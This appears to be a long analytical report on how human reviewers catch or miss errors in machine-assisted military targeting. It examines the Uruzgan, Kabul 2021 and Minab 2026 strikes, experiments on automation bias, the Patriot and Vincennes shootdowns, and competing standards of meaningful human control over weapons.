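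The analysts in Florida noticed the most important contrary evidence and reported possible children. The crew questioned this, and in the exchanges that followed the children were described as adolescents. A controller with the ground force remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon is just as dangerous. The US Army's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, concluded that the ground commander did not understand who was in the vehicles. It blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew, and command posts that failed to pass on evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

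In Endsley's terms, the watchers perceived a great deal but comprehended it wrongly. Suchman cites the security scholar Lauren Wilcox, who uses the case to argue that more accurate vision is unlikely to prevent such mistakes if the watchers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous. Suchman also cites the geographer Derek Gregory, who attributes the failure to a fragile, noisy network of air and ground forces committed to finding a threat.

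Wilcox's conclusion fits this case well, though it may not fit every case, since a clearer picture of a toddler would have been harder to reclassify as an adolescent. Software that put boxes around the children would have given the crew information they already had from the analysts. A rule that any report of children must reach the commander unaltered would have addressed the failure more directly.

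### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans outside the airport, and US forces had intelligence that the next attack might involve a white Corolla. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation. When he parked at home, the crew fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

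Here the watchers were suspicious before they saw Ahmadi do anything. He stopped at a building they associated with the Islamic State, picked up and dropped off colleagues, and loaded the car with containers of water to take home, which the watchers mistook for explosives. The warning was about a white Corolla, which is among the most common cars in Kabul, so it matched a huge number of drivers. The other observations followed from an ordinary day's work, much as the invented driver's five suspicious acts had one innocent cause.

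Eight hours of surveillance helped only if somebody was looking for evidence that Ahmadi was not a bomber, though its length made the case against him look thorough. An hour spent finding out who owned the building, or what the aid organisation did there, might have been more useful than the rest of the day's video. Officers interpreted even the aftermath to fit their suspicion, citing a second explosion as proof that the car had carried a bomb. The military later judged that a propane tank was the more likely cause.

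General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said afterwards that commanders had acted with reasonable certainty that the target was valid. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law, but blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the missile launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended procedures against confirmation bias, including a person in the strike cell whose job is to challenge the others' interpretation.

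Before the drone strike in Uruzgan, some people downplayed doubts that others had raised about the target. Before the Kabul strike, hardly anyone seems to have raised doubts in time, because each new observation could be interpreted to fit the warning that started the surveillance.

### Minab, 2026

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm. The next administration dismantled most of it before the war with Iran. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), US and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026, and the provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab was hit an hour later. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least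 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

The school was a fixed building, so nobody had to interpret a moving figure on a screen. US intelligence still listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. It had been inside the Guard's compound until a wall separated the two.

#### What the satellite images showed

Military Times reports that Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times describes a separate analysis of commercial images, which found that workers had apparently completed the separating walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

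US targeting staff were using imagery last updated seven years earlier, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Los Angeles Times. If that is right, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the walls and playground had appeared, so its age would explain only part of the mistake. The staff may have had poorer images than the commercial ones, or they may have looked at the building without asking whether its use had changed.

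#### The analyst's note

In 2019, an analyst reviewing possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. People familiar with the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the tool was not connected to the official database from which the United States develops its targets, and that nobody passed the information to commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Others reviewed the building several more times in later years, but none updated the database.

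The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. In 2020 the GAO said it had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Under the doctrine of April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so an error in it can put a school on a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

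Such errors take a long time to find. In the mid-2010s, some target data for places where US forces had little experience, such as Syria, was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff began updating several thousand targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. The officers preparing for Iran had much less time to find one wrong entry.

Minab is the clearest failure of the three under the corrected version of the sceptical argument. Someone noticed the likely mistake almost seven years before the attack, but the people who decided never learned of the doubt. An officer reading the database entry in February 2026 would have seen no sign of it.

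#### Checks in the last days

The account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) comes from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The compound in Minab would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. People would normally have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would commonly have sent the target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images for changes. Whether anyone requested this for Minab is unclear. Without that comparison, reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

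The last point explains how several careful people could approve a school as a target. It also shows a weakness in the procedure, because the comparison that could reveal the change happened only if a reviewer was already suspicious.

Central Command reportedly vetted targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. That makes the failure more worrying, because vetting is supposed to include reviewing new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. Public accounts do not show whether the Minab site was vetted or what the reviewers saw.

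No one from the depleted civilian-harm teams reviewed the site either. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was because of the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the teams in planning. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. They included mapping the civilian surroundings and looking for less dangerous ways to attack. A mapper who searched online for schools in Minab might have found this one, but the officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about it.

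#### How far Maven was to blame

The site was entered into Maven with its wrong classification and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials who told the Los Angeles Times that personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI did not know why some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that people who use such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Even if Palantir is right about the contract, the safety problem may remain, because an officer who believes the software checks for stale records has less reason to check for them.

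In March, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame because they had failed to recognise the changes in the images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since closer machine analysis of the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

This account is persuasive about where the mistake began. The wrong label was already years old when staff loaded it into Maven, and none of the published evidence suggests that a vision model mistook the school for a naval base. But Albergotti's sources described how targeting normally works, while the officials who spoke later had taken part in the investigation. Those officials listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with stale intelligence, haste and the staff cuts. Both accounts can be true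 if people created the error and others then trusted software to catch it.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. Such a check could have caught the Minab error, because the missing fact was public, but it would have done little to protect the passengers in Uruzgan.

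#### The UN finding and the unreleased report

On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It found that the school was a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the building was the intended point of impact, which in the mission's view rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. The people who chose the aim point were wrong about what stood there, however accurate the missiles were.

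The mission concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and had acted recklessly, which is more serious than carelessness (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The analyst's note could support the claim that someone in the US system knew of a reason for doubt, but it would not show that the officers who approved the strike knew. The published accounts suggest that those officers did not receive the note.

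The mission also says that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify this adequately, whereas the Pentagon officials described an old facility that nobody had reclassified. Both could be true, since a report of a commander in the building would seem more credible to someone who believed that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. But if there was such a report, stale data cannot be the whole explanation, and it matters just as much who checked the report.

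The mission's report is not legally binding. The US State Department dismissed the report as not credible and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which established the mission. US officials maintain that their forces do not target civilians.

The Pentagon's own report could resolve much of this, but the Pentagon had still not released it in September 2026. By one account, investigators submitted it to Central Command in April. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites three sources who said in July that leaders had still not ordered a standard intelligence review that would help determine what happened. Unless someone has ordered that review since, the report may not fully explain the intelligence failure.

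By mid-October, advisers to the defence secretary were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon would keep some control over the timing, because the 30 days start only when it declares the investigation complete. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. No news of the report's release had appeared by then.

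## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Before the strike on Minab, several reviews failed to correct a database entry that listed a school as a naval facility. Armed forces that let software propose targets rely on human reviewers to catch its mistakes. How well this works depends on how readily the reviewers accept the software's proposals and whether they have other information to check the proposals against.

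### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias, or relying on a machine without enough checking, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission), for example by approving a strike on a water tanker that the software has labelled a launcher. It can also lead them to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). A drone crew might overlook a child because software that normally draws boxes around people has not drawn one around the child.

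People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's output despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In targeting, it can lead to a missed target, or to civilian deaths if the rejected output was a warning.

Both definitions need a benchmark, because following a machine is often sensible. Suppose an analyst is right 70 percent of the time and the software 90 percent (invented numbers), they choose between two answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the software will be right about 79 percent of the time. The analyst should therefore follow it, but will still be wrong in about one disagreement in five, so a single wrong approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was biased. With two possible answers, deferring makes sense whenever the machine is more accurate than the person on that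 kind of case, but reviewers of military software seldom know whether it is.

### Experiments with missiles and aircraft

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, reports a test of how much a computer should help an operator choose which missile to send to a new target. The US Navy was then designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The participants were 64 undergraduates from a class on human–machine interfaces. After about an hour and a half of training and a qualifying quiz, they worked through two trials on printed sheets. One version showed a table of missile data, and the other added icons marking the computer's suggestions. More automation did not necessarily improve performance, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias. Cummings and Guerlain kept the automation of this choice to a minimum.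 The use of students and printed sheets matters because Sharkey's objection to machines that propose a single target rests on Cummings's missile research.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants watched simple gauges while also doing a tracking task, and an automated aid told them what to do. Of 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission, following the aid even though other indications contradicted it and they could have checked.

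Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each identification. After they answered, an adviser usually offered an identification, and they could keep or change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

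Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 percent among those with the least, 25 percent among those in the middle, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

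These rates measure how much people relied on advice, whether it was right or wrong, so heavy reliance was not necessarily a mistake. Participants had good reason to welcome advice, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide.

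Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The figures for distrust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. These percentages were meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, which should be about half of those with AI advice. But the cadet analysis includes 516 trials, which is close to the total with AI advice. That total would be about 524, given 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The analysis therefore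 appears to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the figures would greatly overstate distrust.

### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in a task where participants could not check the answer. In each trial, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed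 with them at random.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant had been wrong, which was about 28 percent of the time in the first experiment. Participants would have done much better by ignoring it. They received no feedback, however, so they could not learn how poor its advice was. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. They had assumed without evidence that the robot was good, rather than disregarding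 proof that it was bad.

Less confident participants were more likely to defer to the robot. Participants also changed their minds less often after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies, so their reluctance to kill gave some protection against the robot's mistakes.

People may be less sceptical of machines than they say. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." However, these participants were explaining a moral choice in writing, while Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did when they were unsure what they had seen. Someone could reasonably distrust a machine's ethics and still trust its memory for images.

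### How far the results carry over

None of the experiments that counted errors used serving officers. The West Point cadets come closest, and they did better than civilians of similar age. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also scored higher in practice (77 percent, compared with 52 percent for the civilians) and took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background makes these differences less likely to explain the result but does not rule them out.

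The screen tasks also differ from targeting in ways that could make real reviewers either better or worse:

- Officers have training, colleagues and legal duties, and on a deliberate target they may have hours. An undergraduate choosing between symbols has none of these.
- In both the aircraft and the robot experiments, participants gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. Software such as Maven presents its proposal first, so a reviewer may never form an independent view.
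- The advice was wrong about half the time. A useful military system would be right far more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation errors with aids that are consistently accurate.

The last two differences suggest that the experiments could underestimate automation bias in practice, so their exact percentages should not be used to predict how many wrong targets an operations centre would approve. Most people deferred to a worthless adviser when they could not check its advice, while far fewer accepted wrong advice when the answer was in front of them, and that pattern does carry over. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gap.

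Armed forces could measure how well their reviewers work by planting known errors among the machine's proposals in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers approve. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn told the September 2026 congressional hearing that tests should include realistic time pressure and show whether operators can interrupt a system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the Patriot crew had reason to think they were the target.

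The first error came from Patriot's software, which wrongly matched the Tornado's speed, height and angle of descent to stored criteria for hostile missiles. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, these criteria were very broad. The Patriot crew then sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

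The Patriot crew therefore had two indications of a threat, a missile symbol and the lack of a reply. Each was misleading for a different reason, but together they seemed to confirm each other. Other units might have supplied evidence against this, but parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal later reported. Accounts of the accident call this operating in "autonomous mode", which here means that the battery had no links to other units, whether or not a person approved each shot.

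The accident fits the definition of an error of commission because the crew followed a wrong recommendation. It is less clear whether they trusted the system more than their evidence warranted. Their best chance of catching the error may have been to notice that the object was flying as one of a pair, or did not move quite like a missile. The operators were newly trained and had little time to notice either sign. The Cove puts the interval from classification to destruction at three minutes, while Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The two figures probably cover different parts of the engagement.

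Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and identification procedures among the contributing factors. Other people had decided several of these before the crew sat down at the console.

Later in the campaign, a Patriot battery killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he returned to his aircraft carrier. Cummings attributes both shootdowns partly to confusing and often incorrect displays and a lack of training.

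### USS Vincennes, 1988

The warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf in July 1988, killing everyone aboard. The controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. According to Cummings, the investigation found nothing wrong with the hardware or software of the ship's Aegis combat system. The system's data were largely correct, but the crew misread them.

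Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong judgement of their own. Cummings emphasises the display, which did not show how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending. Controllers had to work this out during combat, in their heads or on paper, by comparing heights recorded at different times.

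Cummings's explanation fits the mistake about altitude better than distrust does. A person has to know what a machine's output is to distrust it, and the controllers seem to have been mistaken about what their system had recorded. More trust in Aegis would not have helped someone who believed that its data showed a descent, but a display of the rate of climb might have. Distrust could still have affected how the crew handled other information about the aircraft.

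Automation bias explains the Vincennes shootdown poorly and the Tornado shootdown only in part. The Vincennes crew had correct data that were hard to read, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check the machine's error against. Telling operators to be more sceptical of computers would have done little to help either crew.

### What a reviewer adds

In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who has separate evidence, such as a recent photograph from another source, catches 50 of the wrong ones, while a reviewer who sees only the data the software used catches 10.

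A second reviewer of the same data would catch few of the errors the first one missed, because most errors survive review when the data themselves are misleading. Say that 88 of the 100 wrong nominations look convincing in the machine's data and only 12 contain a visible inconsistency. The first reviewer finds ten of the 12. The second can find at most two more, and adding more reviewers could not get the number of errors below 88. If the first reviewer had missed errors at random, the second would catch about a tenth of the remaining 90, or nine.

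| Review of 1,000 nominations | Wrong targets approved | Real targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| One reviewer, machine's data | 90 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Two reviewers, machine's data | 88 | 0 | 8.9% |
| One reviewer, separate evidence | 50 | 0 | 5.3% |
| One of each, if their catches are independent | 45 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Distrustful reviewer who rejects 30% at random | 70 | 270 | 10% |

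The last row shows why a high rejection rate doesn't prove that a review is careful. This reviewer prevents 30 wrong attacks and gives up 270 real targets, but an approved target is as likely to be wrong as one that nobody reviewed.

The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target had little chance of doing better than the reviewer in the second row. With more time but the same data, the officer could at best have found the inconsistencies visible in that data. Kahn and colleagues, however, consider the early reports of such short reviews probably incorrect.

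Adding reviewers can even make the review worse, because each may check less carefully than they would alone if they expect the others to look closely. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", the tendency of people to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group. She suggests that operators may also pass some responsibility to the computer, as if it were another member of the group.

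### Training and displayed confidence

Training is the easiest remedy for armed forces to apply, because it takes place before an operation and need not add time to each decision. The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of training. Cummings cites one study in which training reduced automation bias and another with conflicting results. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it more than those with none. If so, a short introductory course could increase reliance without improving judgement. Training that consists mainly of stories about failures could instead make operators reject good proposals.

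The most useful training would probably give operators many cases with known answers, including wrong proposals that look convincing, and tell them afterwards how they did. This would give them some basis for knowing when the machine is better than they are. They would also need to repeat the training. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that systems which continue to learn need additional training methods, because operators have to keep revising their understanding of what the system does.

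Displaying the software's confidence adds almost no time, and the experiments indicate that people notice such information. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The description of testing had almost no effect on the young civilians. In the larger nine-country sample, participants with perfect practice scores followed AI advice about 20 percent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was not.

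Responding to the description was reasonable, but in these experiments it did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised that. A confidence label can therefore change decisions without improving them. To be useful, the label has to match the system's real error rate.

Suppose the software correctly estimates that half of the 1,000 nominations each have a 98 percent chance of being right and the other half 82 percent. The first half then contains ten wrong targets and the second half 90, so reviewers know to focus on the second. Commanders who refuse every nomination in the second half would avoid 90 wrong attacks but lose 410 real targets. If the software is later used in unfamiliar terrain and still displays 98 percent, the score will direct reviewers away from its new mistakes.

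### Forcing people to slow down

Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice. Software could require a period of deliberation before it shows a recommendation, or show it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust, but the participants were planning healthy meals, not making targeting decisions.

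The study's results give reason for caution about relying on delay. Participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and they could look at the unmarked image for as long as they wanted. Most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. They had seen the symbol for only 650 milliseconds, and looking longer at an image without it could not show them what it had been. A delay is more promising when the reviewer can use it to get more information, or when the first impression is careless and the evidence on the screen is good enough to correct it.

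A compulsory two-minute pause for each of 1,000 nominations would take 33 hours of reviewers' time. The pause is acceptable when the target is a building that will still be there next week. But it may lose a launcher that is about to drive away, and a crew with 12 seconds to stop an incoming missile could not use it.

### Separate evidence and assigned dissent

Giving reviewers separate evidence is the best-supported remedy, although the support comes more from logic and accidents than from a direct experiment. In the worked example, review with separate evidence is the only form that catches many errors without rejecting many real targets. In the Tornado case, a working link to other units would have given the Patriot crew a source that did not depend on its own software or the aircraft's faulty transmitter. Horowitz and Kahn also found that participants changed their answers about three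 to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft or allowed less time. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

The same error can appear several times in merged data, so a reviewer needs to know where each piece of evidence came from, and preferably to see the original photograph or recording.

Gathering separate evidence also takes a lot of time. Ten minutes of fresh surveillance for each of the 1,000 nominations would take 167 hours of sensor time, and some targets would disappear in the meantime. If 100 of the 900 real targets moved away while staff waited, the review would prevent 50 wrong attacks but cause 100 real targets to be missed. Commanders could reserve the check for nominations near homes, schools or clinics. If there were 200 of these, including 40 wrong ones, 33 hours of surveillance would catch 20 of the errors. A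 two-minute pause for every nomination would take the same amount of time, but surveillance uses scarcer equipment.

After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general recommended assigning someone to challenge the others' interpretation. No experiment described here tested that remedy. The closest evidence is a flight-simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings describes. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both commission and omission, and performed better overall. A dissenter could have a similar effect by making colleagues explain themselves.

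The dissenter's access matters as much as the role. A dissenter who sees the same screen as everyone else is another reviewer of the machine's data, and can reduce the wrong approvals in the worked example only from 90 to 88. A dissenter who can request a new image, telephone a regional specialist and pause the strike has a real chance of finding an error. This requires one more skilled person on each shift, and some targets will be lost when a challenge is mistaken. If dissenters object to everything, their colleagues will learn to ignore them.

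### Interface design

The Vincennes display is the clearest argument for a better interface. Showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending saves time during the decision and needn't cause the crew to miss any targets. The expense is in redesigning and testing the display and retraining crews beforehand.

The design of the Tactical Tomahawk controls followed the more general principle of automating the parts of a decision that have clear rules and leaving the rest to the operator. With up to 128 missiles in a single strike, no operator could check each one quickly, so the computer would remove those with too little fuel or the wrong warhead. Choosing among the remaining missiles could depend on information the computer didn't have, such as an intelligence forecast that another target was about to appear. Cummings and Guerlain therefore wanted the operator to examine the options rather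 than just accept a recommendation.

For target identification, the same principle would mean showing reviewers the original evidence, its date and its source beside the proposal. Reviewers would take longer over each target, but would be more likely to find the 12 errors with visible inconsistencies in the worked example. The other 88 errors would still look correct in any display.

Adding explanations of how the AI reached its result is a less certain improvement. Puscas considers explanations important but warns that they complicate the interaction, which can weaken human control. A reviewer with 20 seconds may use them to read the explanation instead of looking at the target. Making the machine less like a person seems to help only slightly. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, participants deferred to a machine that showed its opinion in a text box in 65 percent of disagreements, compared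 with 68 percent for a humanoid robot that talked and gestured.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the earlier comparison of Patriot and Aegis by Kahn and colleagues, also examines Airbus and Boeing cockpits. It concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and that both companies' design philosophies carry risk. Pilots fly the same aircraft often enough to learn how it behaves, but an officer whose software receives a new model overnight may be reviewing its proposals the next morning with no experience of the mistakes it now makes.

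## Human control and responsibility as requirements

Training, better displays and separate evidence can improve a reviewer's work, but somebody still has to decide how much control over an attack people must keep. Campaigners, philosophers, the Pentagon and the UN expert group have each proposed a standard. These standards lead to much the same conclusions except in hard cases.

### Four standards

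Meaningful human control is the demand that people do more than formally approve the use of force, and that their control over it meet a specified standard. Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the article of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons, made the phrase prominent. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) describes its aim as making such control over individual attacks a legal requirement. In a statement to the GGE, Article 36 (2020) proposed banning some systems and requiring meaningful human control over the rest. Part of the phrase's appeal is what Amoroso and Tamburrini call its "constructive ambiguity", which lets governments support it without agreeing on what makes control meaningful.

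The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The first, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it attacks or holds back when the people behind it would have good reason to. The second, "tracing", is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for using it. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the weapon during the attack.

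The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09. Its key sentence, which Lyngaas quotes, requires designs that let a commander or operator apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but doesn't define "appropriate". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the vagueness is deliberate, because the United States thinks the right level varies with the system and the mission, and even between functions of a single weapon.

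In its final report of September 2026, the GGE settled on the phrase "control and human judgement". The group's chair presented the report a week later and said that both are required to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that the report specifies how people exercise both and lists measures for doing so.

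Earlier drafts used the reverse order, "human judgement and control", and delegations spent part of the final week arguing about the change. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Israel's delegate supported the new order because people could easily read the old phrase as meaning ongoing human control over the system's operation. Pakistan's delegate objected that if the text applies "human" only to judgement, readers may conclude that a machine could control itself. The British delegate preferred the new order because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. A boundary programmed into a munition is control in this wider sense, even though nobody is exercising it when the munition turns back, but Pakistan's point was that a person had to draw that boundary.

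### One munition over the sea and over a city

Harpy, the Israeli munition that hunts for radars, is a good test case. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that a newer version, Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours without an operator having to intervene.

Suppose a crew launches such a munition over a patch of open sea that enemy warships are about to cross. A patrol aircraft has just found no civilian vessels there, and the munition will stop searching after 30 minutes. Now suppose the crew launches the same munition to search over a city for nine hours. The enemy parks mobile radars between the apartment blocks and moves them often.

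| Standard | Open sea, 30 minutes | City, nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Probably met | Not met unless a person checks the site before the dive |
| Tracking | Met | Not met |
| Tracing | Met if the officer understands the munition | Can still be met |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A decision at launch is probably enough | Needs more, and the armed force decides how much |
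| Control and human judgement | Limits set before launch are probably enough | States disagree about whether they are enough |

At sea, the officer who orders the launch doesn't know which ship the munition will hit, but can foresee nearly everything that matters about the attack. Someone who reads "individual attacks" strictly could object that nobody chose the ship. In the city, the officer can't estimate the harm to civilians without knowing whether the radar will be in an empty car park or outside a clinic. To control that attack in any meaningful way, someone would have to see the site before the munition dives and be able to call off the attack.

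The difference between the two philosophical conditions, tracking and tracing, is clearest over the city. The munition responds only to radar signals. At sea that is enough, because the signal is practically the only fact that matters to the decision. In the city, an officer would have a strong reason to hold back if the radar stood beside a school, but the munition cannot detect a school and would dive anyway, so tracking fails. Tracing can still succeed, because the deaths can be traced to an officer who knew all this and launched regardless. A person can therefore be fully responsible for an attack without having had adequate control over it.

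The American requirement concerns a weapon's design, which is the same wherever the weapon is used. The munition's design allows a commander to decide against launching it over a city, so a commander who does launch it there does not necessarily breach the requirement, though the attack might well breach the law of war. The Lieber Institute post suggests that a loitering munition in a complex urban setting may need more real-time human input than a defence against drones. That is sensible, but the armed force that wants to attack also judges how much human input is appropriate.

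An important question under the GGE's standard is whether a judgement before launch is enough. Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposed wording doesn't demand constant control, but that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

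Norway's reading handles both cases well. Half an hour over empty sea is unlikely to need a new judgement, but over nine hours in a city both the radars and the civilians move. Norway also tied its reading to the duty of constant care in article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which it takes to require a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Israel's delegate disagreed, maintaining that IHL does not require a human determination in each specific use and that the judgement can be exercised through measures taken beforehand.

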